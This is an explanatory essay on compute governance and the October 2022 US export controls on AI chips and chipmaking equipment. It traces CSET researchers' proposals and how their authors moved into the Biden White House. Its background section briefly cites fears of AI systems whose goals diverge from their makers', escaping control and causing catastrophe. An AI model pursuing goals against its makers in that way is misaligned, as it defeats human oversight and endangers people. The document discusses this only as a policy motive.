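# AI compute governance research and the October 2022 US chip export controls

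## What are AI chips, compute governance and export controls?

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce announced export controls that cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that writes and enforces export controls, issued them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). This was an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect while BIS was still collecting comments. In a press release the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses.

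The controls also mattered to people whose main worry was AI itself. A number of researchers feared that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, either through misuse or because its makers lost control of it. Some of them had come to see compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, as a practical way to influence the technology. Compute governance means trying to steer AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting access to compute. By 2021, several analysts who had studied the chip supply chain from outside government were working in the White House, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that covers China's economy.

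### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, compute and people who know how to combine them. The developer trains a model by running a learning algorithm over very large amounts of data, then runs the finished model for users, which is called inference. Both steps need AI chips, which are processors that do many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen.

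*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months in the deep learning era and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. At that pace, cheaper computing accounts for roughly a 40- to 90-fold increase over the thirteen years. Nearly all the rest came from developers spending more money on larger clusters of chips.

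AI developers kept spending on compute because the returns were fairly predictable. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which each doubling of the compute used to train a model cuts its error on the training task by about the same percentage. These laws are less good at predicting particular skills, which can appear quite suddenly. Better algorithms can also reach the same result with less compute, and some specialised models are capable with very little. Compute is therefore a rough proxy for what an AI system can do, though a useful one for the largest general-purpose models.

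Compute is also physical, which makes it easier to govern. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power supply. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Finally, very few firms can make advanced chips.

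Control over compute is still incomplete. Sastry and colleagues point out that a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what its machines are computing, and that a determined government could build one underground. They distinguish three ways a regulator might use compute: to see who is building what, to change how chips are allocated between developers or countries, and to enforce rules by withholding chips from violators. Export controls are a form of allocation, and they are coarse when they deny chips to an entire country regardless of how the buyer intends to use them.

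### The supply chain

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only a few firms or countries can perform, which lets them deny it to others. The supply chain for AI data centres has several chokepoints.

The AI chip supply chain starts with design. Nvidia, a Californian company, had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to figures collected by Sastry and colleagues. Part of its hold comes from CUDA, its programming platform. Shortly after the October announcement, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), explained that customers who switch to another make of chip must re-solve many hard software problems that CUDA already solves. Google is the large exception. About three quarters of its compute comes from chips it designed itself, according to *Who owns the world's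 compute?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Chip designers everywhere use electronic design automation software, and three firms lead that market: Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics. All three have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, although Siemens of Germany owns Mentor.

A fab, or chip factory, needs machines to make chips from a design. The most important are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The Netherlands blocks their export to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judged that this should, in principle, keep Chinese fabs from producing chips at the two- and three-nanometre generations. (These labels once described the size of features on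 a chip but are now only names, with smaller numbers for newer generations.) Other leading equipment makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. According to CSIS, no advanced fab runs without American machines. The machines need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so Washington keeps some leverage long after a sale.

Nvidia owns no fabs and sends its designs to contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, put TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6.4% and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in third place. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reported that SMIC had also been closing on Samsung in the previous quarter. These rankings measure revenue from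 chips of every generation, so they are a poor guide to who can make the best chips. In 2020, a year for which Sastry and colleagues could separate out the advanced generations, TSMC had about 90% of that business and Samsung had the rest.

A finished AI chip also needs fast memory right beside the processor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), South Korean firms are the main suppliers of this high-bandwidth memory, which some experts regard as a key chokepoint for China's own AI chips. The completed chips go into data centres, most of them American-owned. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of these companies rent out their machines over the internet, so a developer can use a chip without possessing it.

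The United States dominates some of these steps and depends on partners for others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and Germany as the partners that, together with the United States, hold an advantage at nearly every step. To block China's access to the whole supply chain, American officials needed either the partner governments' cooperation or legal power over goods made in their countries.

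### How a US export control works

American export law covers more than goods leaving American ports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over anything "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. According to a BIS rule of May 2020, *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), that phrase covers goods of US origin wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain more than a set percentage of controlled US parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also cover a good made abroad with no American parts, if the maker relied on certain US technology or software, or on a factory whose essential equipment derives from them.

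Once an item falls under the regulations, the exporter checks it against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military applications. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer and the purpose. In 2020 US firms sold China $22.6 billion of goods on the list, and 97.9% of that trade needed no licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022).

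Where the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Each requirement has a review policy. Under a case-by-case policy, officials assess each sale individually. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, which is why CSIS described the October 2022 chip restrictions as a ban in practice, though legally they were a licence requirement.

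The Entity List restricts exports according to the buyer instead of the product. It names companies and people whom the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A seller generally needs a licence to send them anything subject to the regulations, even items that are not on the control list. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote, but it must vote unanimously to remove or change an entry.

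### The Huawei precedent

The first big test of these tools against a Chinese technology company was Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the list, with a presumption that license applications for exports to them would be denied. The bureau cited an indictment that accused Huawei of evading US sanctions on Iran. It added another 46 affiliates in August.

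The listing hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that suppliers argued goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, could still send its designs to TSMC to be made in Taiwan.

In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in a foreign fab now came under US jurisdiction if Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed it and the fab used essential equipment derived from specified US technology. Every advanced fab uses such equipment, so TSMC needed an American licence to make chips for Huawei's affiliate HiSilicon. Chips already in production on 15 May could still ship without a licence until mid-September.

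The May rule applied to chips that Huawei designed itself, so Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies. In August 2020 the Commerce Department (2020) closed this gap by extending the rule to foreign-made goods that would go into Huawei's products, and to any transaction in which a listed Huawei company was buyer, intermediary or end user. It also listed 38 more affiliates.

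CSIS judged that the restrictions devastated HiSilicon and forced it out of the market for several years. Huawei as a whole fared better, partly because BIS kept granting exceptions. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS approved 113 licences for sales to Huawei, worth $61.4 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021, though not all of these sales necessarily took place. Huawei also sold Honor, one of its phone businesses, to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor under its new owner, so Honor could keep buying American technology.

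Chip export controls had a mixed record by 2022. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US could stop a fab in Taiwan from serving a Chinese customer. The effect depended on which licences officials granted and how quickly they responded to a company's attempts to reorganise. The 2020 rule also applied only to Huawei, so other Chinese firms could still have chips made abroad. In October 2022, the Biden administration extended the rule to a whole class of chips for all of China.

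### The AI safety community, the lead and the race

The AI safety community, a loose network of computer scientists, policy analysts and funders who try to reduce the danger from advanced AI, had its own reasons to follow these developments. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies or AI governance institutes, list possible harms that include biological weapons, AI systems that deliberately cause harm because their goals do not match those of their makers, and, at the extreme, human extinction. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. Some effective altruists concluded that preventing extinction should be a high priority and that AI was one of the more likely causes. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, funded much of the early work on AI risk and gave CSET the money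 to start.

Writers on AI safety came to think about China in terms of a lead and a race. Suppose that making a powerful AI system safe takes an extra six months of testing and repair. A developer whose nearest rival is a year behind can take the six months and still finish first. If the rival is only weeks behind, the developer would lose by waiting, and is tempted to skip the work. China has the strongest competitors to the American companies, so on this reasoning a longer US lead gives American developers more time for safety. But if Chinese leaders believe that the United States means to keep them behind for good, they may spend more and accept greater risks, and American developers may then do the same. This pattern is known in AI safety writing as arms-race dynamics.

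Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors, according to The Wire China. For a government competing with a rival state, such a lead is worth having for its own sake. Its value for safety depends on whether AI developers use the time to make their systems safer, which export controls do not require them to do.

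American developers can lead in the quality of their models, the amount of compute they can use, or their access to the most advanced chipmaking, and one lead can change without the others changing. Export controls directly affect compute and chipmaking. They affect models later and less certainly, because a developer with fewer chips can still find better algorithms, rent computers abroad or use chips it bought before the rules took effect.

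## What did researchers propose before October 2022?

Before October 2022, researchers who studied the chip supply chain mostly advised Washington to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment but keep selling it chips. Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET made the fullest case for this in April 2020. The advice drew on an older idea, that whoever supplies compute has some influence over what people do with AI. Researchers associated with Oxford University had been discussing that idea since at least 2017, at first as an open question.

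### From Oxford to CSET

Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant who opposes the controls, wrote in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) that AI alignment circles first popularised the idea of compute as a chokepoint. People in these circles work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He named Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as an indirect source, followed by a 2018 report on the misuse of AI and then by CSET. According to Triolo, a general worry about misuse became a worry about China in 2021 and 2022. He also gave weight to the separate spread of the "choke point" idea among Washington policymakers generally.

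The link to Bostrom is weak. Triolo's own footnote quotes a passage in which Bostrom judged that a company or small group was more likely to pull far ahead in AI by making a critical algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. Bostrom was not discussing what a government could deny to others, but the passage gives more reason to watch algorithms than chips.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues came closer in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. Flynn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, was one of its 26 authors. They were mainly concerned with what criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might do with AI over the next five years, such as automated hacking and drone attacks. Near the end they listed questions for further research, including whether anyone could monitor the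 world's computing hardware. Inspectors already tracked fissile material and chemical plants to enforce weapons agreements, and hardware was an obvious AI input to treat in the same way. A public register of computing resources would help people judge who could mount which attacks, and governments would need one if they ever wanted to limit how people used hardware. Brundage and colleagues also asked whether a register might have drawbacks, such as encouraging wasteful "racing" to own the most computing power.

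Brundage and colleagues were warier of export controls. Governments had used them on encryption software, with poor results. AI algorithms, like encryption software, are intangible and widely useful, so Brundage and colleagues expected officials to consider export controls again, and advised them to avoid these controls or at least be very cautious. This warning was about software and is not an argument against controlling hardware. But Triolo overstates the report's position in saying that it highlighted compute as "a key factor", because the report only listed hardware among the topics to study.

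A month later, Tim Hwang went further in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He had attended the Oxford workshop, though Triolo leaves him out. Hwang argued that hardware production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and harder to move out of a regulator's reach, which makes it a "tangible point of control". He expected export controls and trade policy to play a significant role, and machine learning to become a flashpoint in the economic conflict between the United States and China. He also saw that this control might weaken, because researchers were working on methods that learn from fewer examples or reuse knowledge from other tasks, and developers worried about access to chips would have an extra reason to invest in them.

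Hwang's concerns were surveillance, unemployment and geopolitical conflict. The fear of catastrophe is much plainer in Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute. Dafoe wrote for people who prioritize extreme risks, many of them effective altruists. One of the four sources of catastrophe he listed was AI that surpasses humans in most fields without sharing human values, which could lead to extinction. He thought this much more likely if companies and countries were racing, because safety work probably takes time and money. He especially thanked Flynn, among others.

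The people and the concerns passed from Oxford to CSET, as Triolo suggests. But he dates the turn to China too late, at least for CSET, whose director wrote to the Commerce Department about China's chip industry in January 2019. Compute governance became a named field at about the time he gives. *Compute Governance*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, cites two works from 2021 for its definition of the field.

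### Control the machines before the chips

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on whether to control exports of emerging technologies, including AI. Jason Matheny (2019), the director of CSET, replied by letter. He thought controls on AI software would fail, because software is easy to copy and hard to define in law, and would drive researchers away from the United States. He called controls on AI chips "not currently desirable", since they would push other countries to make their own. He thought controls on chipmaking equipment were likely to work. American firms had 47% of that market, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms just over 17%. The machines were also expensive, fragile and too large to smuggle or steal easily.

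Matheny's letter came fifteen months before Khan and Flynn's paper and already contained the paper's main recommendation. In *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024), Ansgar Baums, a critic of the controls, traced the chokepoint theory to Khan and Flynn's 2020 writings. He is right about the word "chokepoint", which Matheny did not use, but the argument is older.

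In February 2020 Flynn, who had moved to CSET, expanded the letter into a brief, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020). He distinguished general AI software, which engineers use to make specialised tools, from software for one task. He argued that the government could not contain general software and would do harm by trying, because American companies give most of it away to benefit from outsiders using and improving it. He saw software for a particular purpose, such as censorship or surveillance, as a better target, which existing rules could already cover.

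Flynn's advice on restricting chips depended on whether China could still buy the machines to make them. If it could, he expected Chinese firms to build fabs and sell to the customers American companies could no longer supply, which economists call import substitution. His example, which Matheny had also used, was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, so its Chinese builders used a local design. (Both men date the ban to 2016, but Matheny cites a news report about it from April 2015.) Within a year and a half, the machine was the fastest in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese processor industry gained the money and the experience.

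The example fits Flynn's argument well, since he thought the Chinese processors might have been made with imported equipment. But it is only one case, and an unusual one. A government that wants a single prestigious supercomputer can pay almost any price for its processors, whereas a company that sells AI services has to care about cost, and its engineers need software that works with the new chip.

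Flynn's evidence about equipment is a poor guide to how Chinese fabs would respond to a strict ban. He noted that existing controls on chipmaking machines had not led China to replace the machines with its own, probably because they are so hard to make. But he also reported that officials usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the newest, so Chinese fabs could buy most of what they wanted and had little reason to look for local suppliers.

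### Khan and Flynn's argument

Khan and Flynn (2020) turned this advice into a plan with numbers in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

Researchers first explained why the most advanced chips matter. Smaller transistors make chips faster and cheaper to run, so anyone who needs a lot of computation, whether for AI, code-breaking or nuclear weapons design, needs chips at or near the state of the art. Very few companies can make them. A leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion, and the number of firms able to keep up had fallen sharply over two decades. In 2019, 94 chipmakers had or planned the capacity to work at 180 nanometres or below, a level the industry reached in 1999. Only three (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) had or planned capacity at five nanometres. Khan and Flynn argued that,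 since only a few firms could survive, what mattered was whether those firms would be in democracies or in China.

China was trying to become a leading chipmaker. Its government planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years, and state support for SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, equalled more than 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1% to 3% for the three leading companies. SMIC had recently started making small numbers of 14-nanometre chips, about five years behind the best. Khan and Flynn doubted that subsidies alone would close the gap, but thought China might succeed if it could keep buying foreign chipmaking machines.

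Chipmaking equipment was the weak point. The researchers preferred an estimate that equipment accounts for up to 80% of the cost of building a fab, while an industry association put it at 57% of a fab's capital spending. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the world equipment market, and China made about 2% of the world's equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon sold lithography machines that could print chips at 90 nanometres or below at scale.

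Khan and Flynn therefore asked the three governments to refuse licences for lithography machines that could make chips at 45 nanometres or below, and for other types of equipment that their countries' firms dominated. Most of the lithography machines were already on control lists, but officials typically approved the sales. The lists covered EUV machines but omitted some of the more advanced models of an older type, "immersion" machines, which print through a layer of water and can make chips at seven nanometres.

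Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's fab capacity, counted in wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs make chips. Many of those wafers carried old designs with fewer transistors, so China's share was only 3% when Khan and Flynn counted transistors instead, a measure they called quality-adjusted capacity. Under the controls they proposed, China's share of wafers would fall to 10.6% and its share of transistors to 0.2%. The transistor share would fall proportionally further because China's few modern fabs produced nearly all of its transistors.

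Khan and Flynn calculated the drop from 3% to 0.2% by taking a list of the world's fabs and removing every Chinese-owned one that worked at 45 nanometres or below. In their scenario, the machines in those fabs wear out, foreign engineers are no longer allowed to repair them, Chinese firms cannot maintain them alone, and the fabs face closure. They did not estimate how long that would take, so the drop is not a forecast for a particular date. The 3% figure is also rough because, for lack of better data, they assumed that each fab ran entirely at the most advanced level it supported, and they included plans that the owners had not yet carried out.

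Both figures exclude foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Including them, China had 6.1% of quality-adjusted capacity, and it would keep 3.3% if the three governments exempted the foreign owners. Khan and Flynn found it difficult to decide whether to exempt them. One option they suggested was to let existing foreign fabs keep operating but refuse licences for upgrades and new construction.

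A Chinese chip industry in this condition would leave the country dependent on imports, which Khan and Flynn wanted to use as leverage. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea, home to the only firms that would still have much advanced capacity, could agree to refuse chips to particular users, such as the Chinese military, or for particular uses, such as weapons. Khan and Flynn insisted that everyone else in China be able to keep buying, because broader controls would encourage import substitution. A Chinese phone maker cut off from better Taiwanese chips would have to buy from SMIC instead, and its money would fund SMIC's next generation of fabs. In a note, they added that controls on chips might be inadvisable until equipment controls had succeeded in limiting China's fabs.

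A second reason for the condition is to keep leverage. A supplier can threaten to stop sales only while it is still selling, so a government that bans sales of the best chips to a whole country loses most of that leverage. But with selective sales, a chip that a civilian company buys can end up in a military laboratory, and Khan and Flynn did not explain how an exporter or official would find out.

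### Two forecasts about equipment makers

Under the plan, three governments would block their own companies from selling to some of their best customers. Khan and Flynn expected those companies to lose little or no revenue in the long term. They reasoned that the world's demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are, so if Chinese fabs did not make a given chip, fabs elsewhere would buy the machines and make it. They quoted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said after the Dutch government blocked an EUV sale to China that "we'll ship it to customer C and country D".

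This argument is reasonable in the long run, but it has two gaps. First, Wennink was talking about EUV machines, for which ASML had more orders than it could fill, as Flynn's own brief noted. A company with a waiting list loses nothing when one buyer drops out, but most equipment is not in such short supply. Second, Chinese fabs were buying more machines than the market alone would justify. By late 2018 China was the second-largest importer of American chipmaking equipment, ahead of Taiwan, though Taiwan had more fab capacity. Khan and Flynn attributed this to subsidies. If Chinese subsidies paid for the extra machines, no customer elsewhere would replace those orders. Khan and Flynn conceded near-term losses and suggested joint research funding as compensation.

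In 2022, before the October controls, CSET returned to equipment controls in a brief called *Preserving the Chokepoints*, which recommended a new agreement among the supplier countries instead of unilateral controls. Most American equipment makers had so far felt only limited effects from export controls, although they listed them as a risk in their annual reports. They now had more to lose because China had become their largest market. The brief also pointed out that ordinary US controls would typically not stop an American firm from shipping to China from a factory abroad, and Applied Materials already did half its manufacturing in Singapore. The foreign direct product rule could block such shipments for a while, but it would give foreign customers a reason to remove American technology from their supply chains.

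Figures from after October 2022 do not show whether the forecast was right either. Baums's Stimson Center essay reported that ASML's sales to China rose by 64.8% in a year, as Chinese buyers stocked up before restrictions took effect. It also cited an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that American equipment makers stood to lose between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion in annual sales. Stockpiling is a poor guide to long-run sales, and the Rhodium range is wide. Together, the figures suggest that the restrictions had real costs, which came later than the gains.

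Khan and Flynn's other forecast was that China's prospects of building a complete domestic equipment industry were "bleak" for the foreseeable future. This forecast mattered more because the rest of the argument depended on it. If China could build its own equipment, it would not need imported machines or, eventually, imported chips. Khan and Flynn pointed to the extreme complexity of the technology, established firms' decades of experience, central planners' poor allocation of money, and China's lack of engineers with the right skills. SMIC had recruited perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan, but Taiwan has no significant equipment industry, and engineers from the three countries that do would break the law if they helped. Khan and Flynn also cited Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that the United States cut off in 2018 while the company was fitting out a $6 billion fab. The American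 and Dutch suppliers withdrew their staff, and the company halted production.

The Jinhua case is good evidence that one company cannot replace its suppliers within months, but it is not evidence of what a large state can do in ten or fifteen years. Khan and Flynn also noted that by 2017 China's national chip fund had spent at most $1 billion on equipment and materials, compared with $8.3 billion on fabs. They took the small sum as a sign of weakness, but China had less need to spend more while it could buy foreign machines. Their reasoning that a ban on foreign chips would give SMIC captive customers also applies to Chinese toolmakers, who gain captive customers when foreign machines are banned.

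Baums's main objection was that the controls helped Chinese equipment suppliers. Before the controls, he wrote, Chinese chipmakers had paid little attention to these suppliers because better foreign products were available, and earlier state funds had produced waste and corruption. The controls gave the suppliers willing buyers and the full attention of the Communist Party's leaders. He added that managers in the industry rarely believe in lasting chokepoints, since there is usually more than one way to solve an engineering problem. Khan and Flynn's best answer is that machines are far harder to copy than chips, so a captive market would take much longer to produce results. That is plausible, but it means the policy would delay China's progress rather than prevent it, and the phrase "the foreseeable future" doesn't specify how long the delay would last.

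### Khan's menu and the National Security Commission

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, proposed a decision tree instead of a single plan. The first step was to slow the construction of Chinese fabs by withholding EUV and immersion lithography machines, certain materials and some software. If that failed, the United States and its allies could try to slow Chinese chip design by restricting design software and intellectual property. Controls on the chips themselves were the last option.

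Khan's options for that final branch included controls on cloud access to large amounts of compute and on chips that foreign fabs made with controlled American equipment. The foreign direct product rule takes the latter approach. He wanted these controls to target the Chinese military, other state bodies, supercomputing centres and companies close to the government. For everyone else, he repeated the earlier condition that the allies should "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". He also advised against acting alone where buyers could turn to another supplier. He was more flexible than in 2020 in suggesting that the allies might offer to relax export controls in return for cuts in China's chip subsidies.

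By then the idea had reached the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress. The law firm MassPoint quotes one of the commission's reports as recommending export controls to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". The commission was willing for the United States to act both with allies and alone. Baums counted 14 uses of "choke points" in its 2021 report, which also considered equipment the best target. He complained that no one from the semiconductor industry had sat on the commission. The industry's absence would matter most for the forecast about lost sales, because the companies had information that outside researchers lacked, although they also had an obvious interest in the answer.

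### The reasons they gave

The four CSET authors' texts recommend similar policies and defend them on similar grounds.

| Text | Chipmaking equipment | Chips | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, January 2019 | Control | No general controls for now | National and global security, US competitiveness, human rights |
| Flynn, February 2020 | Control first | Restrict only by use and user for now | National security, US competitiveness, human rights |
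| Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Refuse licences, together with allies | Sell for peaceful commercial use | Weapons, surveillance, global stability, keeping fabs in democracies |
| Khan, January 2021 | Refuse licences, along with key materials and software | Sell for peaceful commercial use | Weapons, human rights, secure supply, safe and ethical use of technology |

Matheny's letter, Flynn's brief and the body of Khan and Flynn's paper do not mention human extinction or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. Khan came a little closer in 2021, when he wrote that control over advanced chips would let democracies ensure that technologies such as AI "are developed and deployed safely and ethically". He also warned that China might use them in destabilising ways, for example by starting arms races. But the dangers he listed were military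 AI, surveillance, code-breaking and the design of nuclear weapons.

Some of the same people also wrote about catastrophe elsewhere. Flynn co-wrote a 2018 paper with Bostrom and Dafoe on public policy for superintelligent AI. Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (2021), a Future of Humanity Institute review of the US government's tools for shaping AI, with Fischer, Leung and others. Its acknowledgements include both Flynn and Matheny.

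Someone with no interest in AI catastrophe could have reached the CSET authors' recommendations from worries about Chinese weapons and surveillance alone, and plenty of people in Washington had those worries. The recommendations are therefore weak evidence that the CSET authors cared mostly about catastrophe and left it out because officials would have found it strange. Researchers at Oxford did know how to write for that audience. Dafoe's 2018 agenda opened with extreme risks, but a year later *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019), an article for a national security website, opened with the question of what technological leadership means in an age of AI. Shared authors and acknowledgements show that the two groups knew each other's work, but they are weak evidence of what any one author privately hoped to achieve.

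The reasons researchers gave affected which questions they asked. Dafoe had warned that racing between countries makes an AI catastrophe more likely, and Brundage and colleagues had wondered whether even a register of hardware might encourage a race. Khan and Flynn proposed something much more drastic. They discussed its effects on China's fabs and on the sales of equipment makers, but not whether it would lead either country to take more risks with AI.

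## How did the proposals reach the White House?

The proposals reached the White House mostly because the people who wrote them took jobs there. In 2021 Jason Matheny, Saif Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the Biden administration. Chris McGuire joined them from the staff of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They and their colleagues spent almost two years on the controls. Contrary to CSET's published advice, the controls cut off China's civilian buyers of AI chips as well as its fabs, and the United States imposed them before its allies had agreed to follow.

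The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, many anonymously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a study of the administration's China policy. Their accounts of these years agree on the main events but are not independent, because Carnegie cites The Wire China on several points and both relied partly on people who had designed the controls and had reason to defend them.

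### The money and the people

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* based much of the case for the grant on Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He had also worked at Oxford and the World Bank, according to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*. The foundation thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and believed he broadly shared its interest in finding cost-effective ways to do good.

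One other member of the founding team, director of strategy Helen Toner, had close ties to the AI safety community. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and been an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. Most of the others had more usual Washington careers. They included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military appeals court and a former Pentagon planner of cyber operations.

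Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for the foundation, announced it at the end of February (Muehlhauser 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*). Matheny had already written to the Commerce Department in January, before CSET's public launch, to recommend controls on chipmaking equipment, a policy CSET later became known for supporting.

Open Philanthropy listed preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community" among CSET's goals, so it had hoped the centre's staff would move into government. It was less keen on the kind of policy they went on to write. It thought national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could increase some of the worst risks from AI, including arms-race dynamics. It also worried that CSET might draw the government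 into regulating AI too early.

The foundation gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. An article on CSET's website put the August grant at $42 million and the total at over $100 million. The future officials had left CSET by August, so the first grant probably funded the research they took with them.

Most of them went to the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president.

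| Person | Before 2021 | Post in the Biden administration |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of CSET and member of the National Security Commission on AI | Deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, shared between the NSC and the White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET | NSC senior director for technology and national security |
| Saif Khan | CSET | NSC director for technology and national security |
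| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown professor and CSET fellow | NSC director for technology and national security, later White House special adviser on AI |
| Chris McGuire | State Department official, on loan to the commission as director of research | Member of the NSC technology team |

Matheny had the highest profile outside government, but several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy. He ran the NSC office that pushed for it and got the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to work together. A former Commerce official said Chhabra knew what he wanted from his first day and stretched the existing law as far as it would go.

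McGuire came by a different route, though Matheny had sat on the commission that employed him. Gregory Allen of CSIS considers CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. McGuire also credited the previous administration, telling The Wire China that his colleagues had seen a chokepoint in the supply chain and that President Trump's officials had shown they had the legal tools to use it.

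Buchanan contributed an argument about AI, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that Americans paid too much attention to data and too little to computing power. He later explained his reasons in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast on Chinese technology. A 2020 paper on scaling laws, by researchers who went on to found the AI company Anthropic, had given mathematical support to the intuition, shared by only a few people, that spending more on compute produced more capable systems. The language model GPT-3, released that May, was further evidence. Buchanan said this convinced him and others who were about to join the administration, though they could not yet prove it to anyone else.

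### From machines to chips

During the transition, President Biden's incoming staff received instructions to start work on export controls for chipmaking equipment, according to The Wire China. CSET and the commission had both recommended this measure. The officials later extended the plan to AI chips and decided to use the foreign direct product rule so that companies in other countries could not sell them to China either.

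McGuire and Chhabra, with the NSC's international economics staff, worked out which chokepoints would be effective and what legal powers the government could use. They also had informal contacts with the leading AI companies. By the summer of 2021 they had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, which the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet without the president, had approved. An initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year.

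According to Carnegie, the NSC staff had two arguments for including chips. They believed AI capabilities rose exponentially with computing power over time, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. They also thought China could soon match a cluster of the newest chips by connecting enough older ones, if it was willing to pay for the extra machines and electricity. Selling China chips one or two generations behind the best would then no longer keep it behind in AI.

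The second argument is stronger because it follows from how developers train large models, by spreading the work over thousands of chips. The officials stated the first argument loosely. Under the scaling laws, a developer with half as much compute as a rival is one doubling behind. A restriction has growing effects only if it keeps widening the gap in compute, which depends on how well it limits access to chips and how fast American developers add compute.

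Both arguments conflict with what Khan had published. As late as January 2021, he wanted China's civilian companies to keep buying foreign chips. Within about a year, his office had a plan that covered the whole country. Neither The Wire China nor Carnegie explains when or why he changed his mind, if he did. He was one member of a team and may have accepted a policy he would not have chosen alone.

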